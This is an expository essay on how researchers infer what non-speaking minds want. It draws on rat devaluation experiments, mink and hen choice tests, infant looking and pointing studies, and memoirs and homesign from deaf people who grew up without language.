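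Psychologists can study what an animal wants by changing one thing that should matter to it and seeing whether its behaviour changes accordingly. In outcome devaluation, they make a food less valuable to the animal, such as by letting it eat its fill of that food or by making it ill.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type regardless of whether they pressed it. They then taught some rats to avoid the food they had worked for, and the others to avoid the free food, by pairing eating with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). Finally, they let the rats press the lever without giving them any food.

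Rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed the lever less than rats with an aversion to the free food. This happened whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or alternately within each session. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general effect of having been ill can't easily explain the difference. As in the version that uses satiety, the lever produced no food during the test, so the rats seem to have relied on their memory of which food it used to produce.

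This result helps tell the three choosers apart, if we assume that illness makes a food worse for the rat. A good chooser should press less. An indifferent chooser should press as much as before, since it ignores values, and a perverse chooser should press at least as much, because the food is now even worse. Only the good chooser fits the result, but this depends on the assumption about illness. Someone could still defend the perverse chooser by saying that illness makes food better for the rat. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof therefore still holds, but it no longer gives much reason to doubt what this rat wants.

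Some later experiments give both treatments to every rat. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, for example, each rat received lithium after one food and a harmless saline injection after another. Lithium devalued the pellets for half the rats and a sugar solution for the other half. Any overall effect of the injections is therefore the same for both foods, and each rat's responding for the devalued food can be compared with its responding for the other food.

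Rats do not always pass the test. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned which of two levers to press in response to a particular stimulus. Lithium injections then made some of them eat far fewer of the sucrose pellets they had been earning. In a test without pellets, these rats pressed as much as rats given harmless injections and still chose the correct lever. Once the lever produced pellets again, they pressed less than the other rats. So they had an aversion to the pellets, but it did not affect their pressing until they encountered the pellets again.

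Psychologists call behaviour like this a habit. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) attributes habits to reinforcement, a process that strengthens the connection between a situation and a movement over long training. A rat pressing out of habit resembles the indifferent chooser. Something moves it to press, but an observer would be wrong to say that it was pressing because it wanted a pellet.

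### Value and cause

*Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* credits the two criteria for goal-directed action to Dickinson and Balleine. Devaluation mainly tests the desire criterion, which concerns the outcome's value. An experimenter can test the belief criterion, which concerns the causal link between action and outcome, by changing what the lever does. For example, the experimenter can deliver pellets just as often when the rat doesn't press. A rat that is pressing to get pellets then has no reason to press, even though it likes them as much as ever. The experimenter can also make pressing prevent a pellet that would otherwise have arrived.

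Using both tests helps distinguish a want from a mistake about how to satisfy it. A rat that stops pressing may have lost interest in the food, or it may have learned that pressing no longer helps. If it still eats the pellets eagerly, the second explanation is more likely. Burton and Balleine report that rodents, primates and some birds are very sensitive both to changes in the value of a reward and to changes in whether their actions produce it.

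### Finding out what a food is worth

A rat's pressing may also lag behind changes in its body. Balleine found that newly hungry rats did not work harder for a food until they had eaten it while hungry. Likewise, rats that learned to press when hungry did not immediately press less once they were well fed. Burton and Balleine describe rats that learned, while hungry, to earn food pellets with one action and a sugar solution with another. When the experimenters made them thirsty instead, the rats did more of the action that had earned the solution only if they had already drunk it when thirsty. Studies have found similar effects with warmth, sex and drugs. Dickinson and Balleine call this process incentive learning.

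Illness can have the same delayed effect. In one experiment that Balleine and colleagues describe, thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose in a single session and then became ill. In a later test, they pressed less only if they had tasted the sucrose again since the illness. The others had presumably formed an aversion to it but hadn't discovered this yet. Similarly, after food poisoning, someone may order their favourite dish as usual and find at the first mouthful that they can't stand it.

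Robert Rescorla obtained a different result. His rats pressed a lever for one reward and pulled a chain for another. After a single pairing of one reward with illness, they performed the action that had earned it less often, even though they had not tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the apparatus explained the difference. In their earlier experiments, a rat had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the reward, but Rescorla's boxes had no panel. Perhaps rats need to taste the reward again only to reduce the action furthest from it.

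To test this, they trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. In one session the sequence earned sucrose. Half the rats received lithium immediately afterwards, and the rest received it six hours later, when it would not put them off the sucrose. The next day, with no reward available, the two groups pulled the chain equally often. But the rats that had become ill straight after the sucrose pressed the lever less. In a second experiment, all the rats received lithium immediately, and half then drank the sucrose again. This reduced how much they pulled the chain but did not affect the lever. (Half the rats in each experiment had learned the actions in the opposite order, so the difference was not due to the lever itself.)

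These results make it difficult to say what a rat wanted before it drank the sucrose again. Its lever pressing suggested that it had lost interest, even though it still pulled the chain as if it had not. The researchers' explanation is that cues associated with the sucrose directly influence the last action, while the earlier one depends on the value the rat remembers. If so, the rat may have no single attitude to sucrose.

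Experience may also teach an animal what to seek when it is hungry or thirsty. Burton and Balleine cite a study in which young rats deprived of food did not look for it unless they had previously eaten while deprived. The same was true of water. It seems that a young animal can need something without yet wanting that thing in particular. It would then have a motivation it could not convey, but only because it did not yet have a definite goal to convey.

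### What mink will pay to swim

Devaluation can show that an animal wants a particular thing, but not how much that thing matters to it. To measure this, researchers test how hard the animal will work to get it. They can have it press a lever or push open a heavy door, then require more presses or add weight to the door.

American mink on fur farms live in small wire cages, though wild mink patrol territories one to four kilometres long and often hunt in water. Georgia Mason, Jonathan Cooper and Catherine Clarebrough tested what farmed mink would work for in *The welfare of fur-farmed mink* (2001), published in *Nature* as *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*. They gave each of 16 mink an ordinary farm cage connected to seven compartments. One led to a pool about 1.5 metres long, with water 20 centimetres deep. Others contained a hay nest, a raised platform, a plastic tunnel, toys such as tennis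 balls, and unfamiliar objects such as traffic cones, which the researchers changed daily. The last compartment was empty, in case the mink only wanted more space.

To enter a compartment, a mink had to push through a door. The researchers raised the weight on the doors in steps from nothing to 1.25 kilograms, keeping each weight for a week, and recorded every visit. They then calculated how sharply visits fell as the price rose, which economists call the elasticity of demand:

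elasticity = change in log(visits) ÷ change in log(price).

Suppose that doubling the weight from 0.5 to 1 kilogram cut a mink's visits to the pool from 20 to 18, but its visits to the toys from 20 to 5. The elasticity would be about −0.15 for the pool and −2 for the toys. The mink visited both equally often at 0.5 kilograms, but it was much less willing to give up the pool. The number of visits alone can therefore be a poor measure of how much an animal values something, just as a person may visit the kitchen more often than the doctor without caring more about it.

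The mink valued the pool most by all four of the study's measures. Their demand for it fell least as the weight they had to push increased, they spent the most total effort on it, and they pushed the heaviest weights to reach it. It also ranked first on a measure economists use to estimate how much benefit a buyer gets beyond the price paid. According to Science News' *Consumer survey*, however, the mink pushed only 17 per cent more weight in total for the pool than for the hay nest, the next-best option.

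The researchers then blocked access to one thing at a time for 24 hours and measured the stress hormone cortisol in the urine of 14 mink. Cortisol rose by about 50 per cent when the mink had no food and by about 34 per cent when they could not reach the pool. It did not rise when they lost the hay nest or the empty compartment. Assuming that cortisol rises when an animal can't have something it wants, this supports the ordinary reading of their choices, which is that they chose what they wanted. If they had disliked the pool, losing access to it should have relieved them rather than raised their cortisol.

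The comparison with food is less certain. Mason and colleagues report that the two increases in cortisol did not differ significantly, but the test statistic in their manuscript, *t* = 2.47 for 14 animals, would normally indicate a significant difference, so it may be a misprint. Either way, 14 animals are too few to show that two effects are equal. Mink whose cortisol rose more when the pool was closed also became more active, so exertion may explain some of the rise.

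Cooper later co-wrote a review of the evidence on mink and water, *To swim or not to swim* (Vinke, Hansen and colleagues, 2008). It agrees that most mink work hard to reach a pool. But some never use one, and mink that have never had one show no consistent increase in repetitive behaviour, a common sign of poor welfare. Taking a pool away from mink that are used to it can cause short-term stress. The review concludes that swimming is probably not an innate need, and that the pool itself creates the desire to use it.

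If they are right, the experiment partly produced the want that it measured. A farmed mink that has never seen a pool would not have an unexpressed desire to swim, although it might work hard to reach a pool once it had tried swimming. It may still have some broader unmet motivation that a pool would satisfy. The reviewers think that mink use water mainly in connection with foraging, and one study found that a bath was more attractive around feeding times. Mink also work hard for a running wheel. A mink that swims in a pool may therefore be after prey, or just a chance to be active, rather than swimming itself.

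### Wants that nobody thought to test

The mink could not choose a river, live fish or a way out, so the results rank the pool above hay and tennis balls but don't show how it compares with anything else. A mink might care most about something none of the compartments contained, and its visits would not reveal this. The empty compartment helps protect against one misinterpretation, but researchers can only add such a control for a misinterpretation they have thought of.

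Researchers can also miss a preference for something they did offer, depending on the other options available. *Shedding a light on dustbathing preferences* describes a test in which hens could dust-bathe in peat or sand, each under bright or dim light. The hens took 43 dust baths in bright peat, 8 in dim peat, 1 in bright sand, 2 in dim sand and 5 in a central area with wood shavings. If the researchers had provided only sand, the hens would have seemed indifferent to the light and barely interested in dust-bathing.

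When a hen dust-bathes, she crouches, lies down, rubs loose material through her feathers, then stands and shakes it off. *Effects of Dust Bath Design on Hen Behavior in New Aviary Systems* notes that hens with no suitable material will make these movements on bare wire mesh. Researchers call this sham dust-bathing. It is an example of vacuum activity, which is behaviour that occurs without its usual object. Vinke and colleagues list vacuum activity as one possible sign that an animal has a need its surroundings do not meet.

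This kind of evidence could partly avoid the limits of choice tests, because a hen can start sham bathing before anyone has thought of offering her dust. But it is less clear what she wants. She might want dust, or only to make the movements, or the movements might begin automatically without her wanting anything in particular. *Animal Welfare and Food Safety Aspects of Confining Broiler Chickens to Cages* reports that junglefowl, the wild relatives of domestic chickens, dust-bathe more vigorously than usual when they get suitable material after a period without it. This counts against the idea that making the movements on wire is enough. It doesn't show that a hen on wire has dust as a goal, since an urge could build up in her even if she represented no goal. Evidence that hens will push through weighted doors to reach peat is more suggestive of a goal, because they have to do something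 other than dust-bathe to get it.

Researchers also disagree about how much the lack of dust matters to a hen. *Welfare of broilers on farm* treats sham bathing as a sign that cages fail to meet chickens' needs. Widowski and Duncan argued in 2000 that hens dust-bathe because it is pleasant, not because they need to. A hen could want dust on either view, just as a person can want to go dancing without suffering much by staying home.

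Sham bathing is easy to interpret because people have seen hens bathe in real dust. Someone who had seen only caged hens might still work it out, because the rubbing and shaking suggest loose material, and the observer could offer several kinds and see which the hens used. Other wants may not produce such distinctive movements. A social animal caged alone may only pace, and it might pace the same way whether it wanted company, food, more room or a way out.

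## Experiments with infants who cannot yet speak

Young infants cannot say what they want, and they cannot work for it as mink do, since a five-month-old can't yet crawl. Much of what psychologists know about them therefore comes from measuring how long they look at things. Unlike animals, most infants will be talking within a year or two, and researchers can then compare what they say with what they seemed to know and want before they had words.

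### What longer looking means

In a typical looking-time experiment, an infant sees several things of one kind, then something of a new kind. Perszyk and Waxman (2019), in *Infants’ advances in speech perception shape their earliest links*, showed three- and four-month-olds from English-speaking homes eight drawings of dinosaurs or eight of fish while playing recorded speech in a foreign language. They then showed a new dinosaur and a new fish side by side. Infants who had heard German spent 59 per cent of their looking time on the animal of the new kind, which suggests that they had grouped the earlier drawings together. Infants who had heard Cantonese, whose rhythm is less like that of English, spent 51 per cent, which is no better than chance.

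The main weakness of the method is that longer looking has several possible explanations. In earlier studies in which infants heard English, three-month-olds looked longer at the familiar kind of animal and four-month-olds at the new kind. Researchers count either preference as success, because an infant who consistently looks longer at one kind must be able to tell the two apart. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether the infant finds the picture surprising, attractive or hard to make out, or show that the infant wants the animal pictured.

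A careful design can rule out some of these explanations. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Fourteen- to Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Use Explicit Linguistic Information*, tested 60 Korean infants. A woman put a ball in a box and left, and a second woman moved it to a cup. When the first woman came back, the second told her either "The ball is in the cup!" or just "The ball and the cup!" The first woman later reached into one of the containers. Infants who had heard the full sentence looked longer if she reached into the box, while those who had heard only the two nouns looked longer if she reached into the cup. The groups showed opposite patterns, so the infants can't simply have found one container more interesting.

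The researchers concluded that the infants expected her to look where she believed the ball was. If so, infants understand something about belief before they can say much, which counts against Davidson's claim that the concept of belief requires language. But the infants had to understand the sentence to pass the test, so they already had some language.

Infants' behavior after a surprising event can also help explain why they look at it. Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, tested 110 eleven-month-olds, some of whom saw an object seem to pass through a solid wall or stay up without support. When given the object afterwards, infants who had seen it pass through the wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen it float tended to drop it. They seem to have wanted to investigate what had puzzled them, although they could not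 have asked about it.

### Tight and loose fit

If infants can distinguish things they have no words for, their wants might depend on such distinctions too. The best-known evidence concerns how tightly objects fit together. Choi et al. (1999) give the example of putting a book into a box that fits it exactly. An English speaker would say that the book goes *in* the box, even if the box were much too big. A Korean speaker would probably use the verb *kkita*, which roughly means to fit things together tightly. The verb also applies to pushing a ring tightly onto a pole, where English speakers would use *on*.

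Hespos and Spelke (2004), in *Conceptual precursors to language*, asked whether infants notice the difference between tight and loose fits before they learn the words of English or Korean. They tested five-month-olds growing up in English-speaking homes. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Which comes first, language or thought?* (2004), different groups of infants watched cylinders going in and on containers that fitted tightly or loosely, until they grew bored and looked away. The researchers then showed them other objects that fitted tightly or loosely. A change in the fit held the infants' attention again for a while. Hespos and Spelke also found that infants divided a continuous range of such actions into tight and loose fits, as Korean-speaking adults do.

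American college students did not notice the change in fit. But they had not lost the ability to see it, because English-speaking adults can easily tell tight from loose once someone points out the difference. They can also describe it in English, by saying a lid is snug or a ring rattles on its pole.

Infants might have been responding to how the objects looked, for example to the visible gap around a loose cylinder. *To generalize or not to generalize* tested this explanation. Five-month-olds watched one object cover another, either tightly or loosely, until they lost interest. They looked longer again when one object then went inside another with a different fit. Other infants first watched a visually similar event in which one object only hid the other, and they did not respond to the change. The infants therefore seem to have responded to the physical fit. Korean-speaking adults responded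 in the same way.

McDonough, Choi and Mandler (2003), in *Understanding spatial relations*, found that somewhat older infants, aged 9 to 14 months, could recognise the same spatial relation across many different objects. The infants watched pairs of films that all showed, for example, one thing going tightly into another. They then saw a new example of this relation on one screen and a different relation on another. Where they looked showed that they distinguished tight containment from loose containment and from loose support (one thing resting on another). English-speaking adults distinguished tight containment from loose support, a difference English marks with "in" and "on", but not from loose containment. Korean-speaking adults did distinguish tight from loose containment.

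The contrast between the adults may be less simple than it looks. In *Tight and loose are not created equal*, Norbury, Waxman and Song (2008) report that tight and loose fits do not draw equal attention to fit, for speakers of either language. Whether an adult notices a change could therefore depend partly on which kind of fit the adult sees first.

Spelke concludes from the infant studies that people are born with a system for thinking about objects that does not depend on language. It is less clear that five-month-olds have a *concept* of tight fit that they can freely combine with others, rather than just an ability to sort what they see. Some evidence suggests they do more than sort, since they use tight fit to predict how a container will behave when someone moves the object inside it. At the least, a distinction can guide infants' expectations months before they have a word for it,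 and even if their language has no single verb for it.

### Words and what children notice

Hagihara, Barbir and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Origins of Cross‐Language Effects*, tested 236 children who had begun to learn such words. The children spoke either English or Japanese and were mostly aged between two and four and a half. English speakers use "put in" for both a key in a lock and a ball in a box, while Japanese has separate verbs for fitting something in, sliding it into a slot and putting it through a hole. For fastening clothes, English has "zip", "hook" and "button", but Japanese speakers usually say *shimeru* for all of them.

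An experimenter performed an action, such as sliding a disc into a slot, and described it with a verb. The child then chose one of three sets of objects to do the same thing. One set looked quite different from the experimenter's objects but allowed exactly the same kind of action. Another looked more like them but did not allow it. A third of the time, a child choosing at random would pick the set that allowed the same action.

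English speakers who heard "put in" chose the set that allowed the same action about 56 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent when they heard a more exact description, such as "slide in". This is evidence against the idea that a broad word makes children think in broad categories, which would have led those who heard "put in" to pay little attention to exactly how the disc went in. Japanese speakers showed a similar pattern with clothes. They matched the way of fastening about 78 per cent of the time when they heard *shimeru*, but only about 19 per cent when they heard an accurate, less common verb for zipping, hooking or buttoning.

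Each child had only three trials, and the experimenter had just shown them what to do, so the results do not show what children would notice unprompted. But the results are evidence against the idea that children stop seeing a distinction as soon as their everyday word does not mark it. They also suggest that a more exact word can communicate less well if the listener is not used to it. To find out whether a toddler wants the lid that snaps shut, an adult might do better to hold up two lids than to ask about tightness.

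### Why infants point

Looking-time experiments show what infants can tell apart, but pointing is better evidence of what they want. A one-year-old who points at a dog may want to touch it, get an adult to look at it, or enjoy the sight with the adult. In *Twelve-month-olds point to share attention and interest* (2004), Ulf Liszkowski, Malinda Carpenter and colleagues tried to separate these motives by varying how an adult responded.

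An infant sat with an experimenter while interesting objects, such as puppets, appeared at a distance. When the infant pointed, the experimenter reacted in one of four ways. With some infants, she looked back and forth between the object and the infant and talked excitedly about the object. With others, she talked happily to the infant but ignored the object, looked at the object but ignored the infant, or ignored both.

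Infants pointed on more occasions when the experimenter shared their interest than when she attended only to them or only to the puppet. In those last two cases, though, they tended to repeat the gesture more while the puppet was there. The researchers took this to mean that these infants were still trying to get her to share their interest and gave up over time.

The reasoning resembles that of outcome devaluation. If an infant wanted only a cheerful face, the experimenter's happy talk should have satisfied it, and if it wanted only to make her turn her head, a look at the puppet should have been enough. Neither worked as well as both together. The repeated pointing is harder to explain if the infants simply found the combined reaction more enjoyable, without wanting her to share anything, since an infant who had merely learned that pointing was dull would have little reason to try again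 at once.

Infants can also ask for an absent object by pointing. *Prelinguistic Infants, but Not Chimpanzees, Communicate About Absent Entities* (Liszkowski and others, 2009) reported that twelve-month-olds pointed to the empty place where objects they wanted had been. The adult could understand this because she had seen the objects there too, but the gesture would mean little to someone who had not.

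### When the message fails

Roberta Golinkoff studied what infants do when an adult misunderstands them. In one exchange she recorded, a 14-month-old called Jordan sat in his high chair, made noises until his mother turned round, and pointed towards the kitchen counter. She held up the milk, but he shook his head and kept pointing. She tried the jelly, which he also refused, and then some other things. When she picked up a sponge, he leaned back, put his arms down and relaxed.

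Jordan wanted something more specific than his first signal conveyed. When he pointed at the counter, he could have meant the milk or the sponge, but he accepted only the sponge. His mother's offers worked much like a choice test, except that he had started it himself and could reject any of them. He may have decided on the sponge only when he saw it in her hand, but his earlier refusals at least show that he would not accept just anything from the counter.

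In *"I beg your pardon?"* (1986), Golinkoff described mealtime exchanges between infants and their mothers as negotiations over failed messages. When a signal failed, infants repeated it, added to it or replaced it with another. Researchers use the same kinds of behaviour as signs of intentional communication in dogs and chimpanzees.

In *Infants communicate in order to be understood* (2010), Gerlind Grosse and colleagues tested whether infants make such repairs only to get the object they want. In the most important condition, an adult misunderstood an infant's request but happened to hand over the right object. Infants as young as 18 months were more likely to try to correct her than when she had understood them. They seem to have wanted to be understood as well as to get the object. If so, an infant can have two wants at once, and getting the object satisfies only the more obvious one.

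Toddlers' tantrums might be explained in the same way, as the frustration of children who know what they want but cannot say it. For *Relations between toddler expressive language and temper tantrums in a community sample*, Brittany Manning and colleagues (2019) surveyed the parents of about 2,000 children aged 12 to 38 months. Late talkers, who at around age two had fewer than 50 words or did not yet combine words, were nearly twice as likely as other children of that age to have severe tantrums.

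This fits the frustration explanation but does not establish it. Children use language to calm themselves and to follow an adult's explanations, so a late talker might find it harder to recover from any disappointment, even when adults understand what she wants. Some difference in early development might also both delay speech and make tantrums worse. Or parents who are worried about a child's speech may notice or remember more tantrums. Researchers cannot tell from a survey of this kind whether a toddler screams because nobody understands that she wants the blue cup or because an adult has refused to give it to her. They would need to record what happened before each tantrum and whether it ended when an adult worked out what the child wanted.

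### Putting early memories into words

In *Breaking the Barrier?* (2002), Gabrielle Simcock and Harlene Hayne tested whether children who have learned to talk say what they could not say before. They introduced children aged 27, 33 or 39 months to the "Magic Shrinking Machine". A child pulled a lever to turn on some lights, dropped a toy into the top and turned a handle. After some odd noises, the child opened a door and found a smaller version of the toy.

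Six months or a year later, the researchers asked the children to say what they remembered, pick out photographs of the toys, and show how the machine worked. Parents reported which words relevant to the game their child could say, both at the time of the game and at the later test. The children could already talk to some extent when they played the game, so the experiment concerned memories formed before they had particular words, rather than before they had any.

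The children remembered more than they said. Many could recognise the toys or work the machine even when they said little about the event. By then they had learned many new words, including words for parts of the game, but no child described the event using a word he or she had not known when it happened. A child who had learned "handle" after playing with the machine might turn the handle correctly without using the word.

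If wants behave like these memories, children who learn to talk may still be unable to report what they wanted earlier. But children this young often say little about the past even when they have the words, so their silence does not show that they were unable to put the memory into words. In *Fragile but Real* (2007), Gwynn Morris and Lynne Baker-Ward found that some children could. They let two-year-olds use a bubble machine that worked only with a particular colour, then taught colour words to those who did not know them. Back at the machine, a minority of these children used their new word to say which colour had made it work.

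Memories from this age can also last for years. In *Magic Memories* (2012), Fiona Jack, Simcock and Hayne interviewed 46 children six years after they had played with the shrinking machine. Nine could describe it, including two who had been under three when they played. These accounts are weaker evidence of translation, because children were more likely to remember the game if their parents had talked to them about it soon afterwards. A child may have been recalling the parent's words as well as the event.

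### How far the analogy extends

Jordan's mother found out what he wanted after a few guesses because she already knew a lot about him. They could see the same counter, and she had some idea of what babies eat and play with. She could also tell from a shaken head or a relaxed body whether she had guessed right. Even so, she would have needed luck if he had wanted a tune he had heard the day before. Someone trying to understand a bat or an alien might first have to discover what counts as refusal.

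Most infants also want things that people around them have wanted and have words for, and they are on their way to learning those words. Some deaf children who have no access to a language even invent their own signs. Infants are therefore good evidence that a mind can have definite wants it cannot yet express, but their difficulty is practical, and they usually overcome it with time and the help of a patient adult.

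Hearing may be the closest an infant comes to having something that adults cannot recover. Babies can at first distinguish the sounds of all languages, but after their first year they become less sensitive to those they do not hear around them. As Spelke notes in the Harvard Gazette, adults can improve with training but rarely hear foreign sounds as well as native speakers do. If a baby preferred one such sound to another, its parents might struggle to detect the preference. But speakers of a language that uses those sounds could easily hear the difference, and a linguist could describe it.

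## Reports and tests of people without language

A few people reach adulthood without ever learning a language. Most are deaf people whose hearing families could not sign and who did not go to school. Others lose language, usually after a stroke or other brain injury. They may still think with ideas they learned through language, whereas people who never had one must have formed their ideas some other way. Those who learn a language late can describe what they remember of life before it. Ribot, in *The General Ideas of Infants and Deaf-Mutes*, valued such testimony because it lets psychologists compare the same person's mind before and after language.

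### Ballard and the origin of the world

Melville Ballard lost his hearing in infancy and started at a school for deaf children when he was nearly eleven. He later became an instructor at the National College in Washington. Samuel Porter published Ballard's recollections in about 1881, some thirty years after Ballard started school, and William James quoted them at length in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890).

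Before he went to school, Ballard communicated with his family by natural signs and mime, mostly about everyday matters at home. When he was eight or nine, he began to ask himself on rides with his father how the world had come into being. He once looked at a stump and wondered whether the first man had risen out of it. He dismissed the idea as absurd, since the stump was only what remained of a tree that must have grown out of the ground. He knew that people have parents and that plants grow from seeds, so he wondered where the first person and the first plant had come from. He gave the question up several times, but he still wanted the answer and kept returning to it until he started school.

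If Ballard remembered this correctly, he wanted something definite that he could convey only in part. When his mother pointed to the sky with a solemn look and told him of a being who lived there, he managed to ask whether it was the sun, the moon or a star. She also told him, years later, that he had once asked about a dead uncle, who looked to him as if he were asleep. Her memory is some independent evidence that he had such questions, but it also means that some of what he wrote came from her, which is a reason for caution.

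James thought Ballard's case showed that thought without language is perfectly possible. The philologist Max Müller held that thought and speech are inseparable, and according to Ribot he defended this view against thirteen critics without conceding anything. James and Müller disagreed less than it seems because, as James pointed out, Müller counted any symbolism as speech, even mental imagery. A boy who thought in pictures would therefore not have been a counterexample to his view.

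In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein raised a different doubt, asking whether Ballard could be sure that he had translated his wordless thoughts into words correctly. He did not accuse Ballard of misremembering, but he did not know what such recollections show about a person's past. The boy may have looked at the stump, thought of people and trees, and felt puzzled. The adult Ballard, who had words for origins and the universe, could have described that puzzlement as a question about how the world began. Nobody could now establish whether the boy's question was that precise. The children who played with the shrinking machine did not describe it in words they had learned since, so it would be unusual if Ballard had translated his early thoughts accurately, although he was much older than they were.

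Writing in 1855, Peet described a belief that God had given some untaught deaf people a special revelation, which they could not report only because they lacked language. The evidence was that they attended worship and seemed to enjoy it. Peet thought the known facts were against this belief, and imitation is a simpler explanation for their behavior. Believers could also have asked deaf people who had since learned a language whether they had received such a revelation.

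### D'Estrella's theory of the sun

James published a second case, that of Theophilus d'Estrella, in the 1892 paper *Thought Before Language*. D'Estrella was born deaf and grew up in San Francisco, where he entered a school for deaf children at about nine. He later taught art. He said that before school he had thought in pictures and in signs of his own.

As a small boy, d'Estrella believed that there was a new sun every day, but he could not understand how it rose and set. One night he saw boys throwing and catching balls of burning yarn, and he concluded that a great, strong man was hiding behind the hills, throwing the sun up each morning and catching it each evening. He decided that the stars were the man's lamps, like the gas lights in the street, and that a cold wind meant the man was angry, because angry people breathe hard. D'Estrella also remembered stealing as a child and coming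 to feel that this was wrong, though no one had explained it to him.

D'Estrella's account is in some ways more convincing than Ballard's because it explains where his ideas came from. A boy doesn't need words to notice that the sun goes up and comes down like a ball. But when James published the account, d'Estrella had been using language for about thirty years, and he may have made his early ideas more coherent as he retold them. He also used some signs as a boy, so his case does not show what someone would think with no means of communication.

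### Keller's life before words

Helen Keller became deaf and blind at 19 months and was six when her teacher, Anne Sullivan, arrived. About twenty years later, in *The World I Live In* (1908), she gave a very different account from Ballard's. She wrote that she had lived in a "no-world", without will or intellect, carried along by a blind impetus. She said she had felt anger, satisfaction and desire, which led other people to suppose that she willed and thought.

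Yet she also described asking for ice cream. When she wanted some, she had a delicious taste on her tongue and felt the handle of the freezer turning in her hand. She made the sign for it, and her mother knew what she wanted. This seems to be a goal-directed desire, though she denied having had a will. In her earlier autobiography, *The Story of My Life* (1903), she recalled locking her mother in the pantry and laughing as she felt the pounding on the door. She also remembered touching people's lips as they talked, moving her own lips without result, and becoming so angry that she kicked and screamed. She seems to have wanted to do whatever they were doing, without knowing what it was.

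*The World I Live In* also describes a childhood dream in which something crept towards Keller. She wrote that its evil intent had terrified her, although she then had no words for intention or purpose. If she was right about the dream, she could already think of another creature as having a purpose.

Perhaps Keller was denying only that she had ever reflected on her wants or chosen between them. There are reasons to doubt even that denial. She inferred that she had not thought partly because she did not remember wrinkling her forehead, which is weak evidence. She also followed the theologian Emanuel Swedenborg, who held that freedom and rationality make people human, and she believed language had given her both faculties. Readers also had reason to be wary of her memory. At eleven she wrote a story that closely resembled one someone had read to her years before, and she later admitted that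 she could not always tell her own thoughts from those she had read. She warned, in the book that describes the "no-world", that what people suppose they thought as children may differ greatly from what they experienced.

Her account still conflicts with those of Ballard and d'Estrella, although differences between their childhoods may explain some of this. Both boys could see, and Ballard could watch how animals and plants reproduced. He was also eight or nine when he began to wonder about the origin of the world, while Keller was six when her life without words ended. But she had heard speech for her first 19 months, so she had not been without language all her life.

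### Ildefonso and the dark time

Ildefonso, a deaf man from Mexico, was in his twenties when Susan Schaller met him in Los Angeles. According to Neuroanthropology's *Life without language* (2010), he had grown up with hearing parents who could not teach him sign language. Schaller described their lessons in *A Man Without Words* (1991). At first he only copied her signs. She then pretended to teach the word "cat" to an imaginary pupil while he watched. After many attempts he suddenly understood that things have names, and he began pointing at one object after another, demanding the sign for each.

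He clearly wanted this, but he may not have wanted it before. He may have been frustrated for years that other people were doing something he did not understand, but he could not have wanted the name of the table until he had some idea of what a name is. So the lesson may have created his desire for names, much as swimming may create a mink's desire for a pool.

Other things had mattered to him all along. The colour green upset him, and Schaller eventually realised that he associated it with the border patrol, whose officers wore green. He had a specific fear of these officers and presumably wanted to keep away from them. Anyone who knew about the border patrol could understand this, but he had not been able to explain it to her.

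After Ildefonso had learned to sign well, Schaller asked him many times what it had been like to think without language. He disliked the question. He called those years the dark time, acted out a man who looked stupid and confused, and preferred to talk about how he had learned to sign. He may have been ashamed, he may have had nothing to report, or he may have remembered something that he still could not put into signs. An observer could not tell these explanations apart, and every report of this kind has the same problem. If Ballard or Keller had once wanted something that they never learned to put into words, it would be missing from their memoirs.

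Nearly everything known about Ildefonso also comes from one person, his teacher, who admired him. Researchers never tested what he could do before he met her.

### Signs that deaf children invent

Tests of people who still lack a language do not depend on such memories. Many deaf children whose families do not sign invent their own gestures, which researchers call homesign. The nineteenth-century paper *On Thought without Words, and the Relation of Words to Thought* held that these signs are very simple and neither suited nor intended to express abstract ideas.

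The evidence in Ribot suggests that people without language can convey much more than a wish for bread. Gérando, an early writer on the education of deaf people, collected about 150 invented signs. Some were for objects, such as a pair of horns for an ox. Others were for forgetting, in which the signer passed a hand quickly across the forehead and shrugged, and for the past, in which the signer threw a hand over the shoulder several times. To ask a question, the signer could express two contradictory statements and look uncertainly at the other person. Ribot thought that these signs were often vague and never fully separate from the things they imitated, but a person could still use them to refer to the past and ask questions.

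Susan Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues have filmed deaf children at home since the 1970s. The children's hearing parents did not sign to them, and the children were making little progress with speech. They used gestures to make requests, but also to comment on things and ask questions. One child pointed at a toy grape and made a gesture for eating, apparently to remark that grapes are food. Another time, the same child made the eating gesture and pointed at a visitor to invite her to lunch. A child might also point at his father's empty chair and make a gesture for sleeping to report that his father was asleep in another room.

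Homesigners' comments matter because some animal signals might be only demands. If a homesigning child gains nothing from announcing that grapes are edible, she most likely wants someone else to pay attention to this too. Twelve-month-olds seem to have a similar motive when they point, but homesigners can say much more about what interests them.

In a 1998 study, Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander compared four homesigners in the United States with four in Taiwan. The children's combinations of gestures had much the same structure in both places and were more like each other's than like their own mothers', so the children had not simply copied their parents. It seems that a child can create part of a language without hearing or seeing one.

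This makes homesigners good evidence that wants do not depend on learning a language, but much weaker evidence about dogs or pigeons. The children have human brains, which may give them abilities that other animals lack, and they live among people who share their meals and respond to their gestures.

### Seven without a word for it

In *Number without a language model* (2011), Elizabet Spaepen and her colleagues tested whether homesigners can represent exact numbers. They studied four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional sign language or number words. All four had jobs and lived among people who count and use money.

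The adults held up fingers to show how many things there were. They were accurate for sets of up to three, but for larger sets the number of fingers was often only close to the right one. They made similar mistakes when they tried to put out the same number of objects or to tap as many times as the experimenter had, so the problem was not just with communicating the number. Their errors resembled those expected from the approximate sense of number that people share with other animals. Hearing Nicaraguans who had not been to school but knew how to count did much better.

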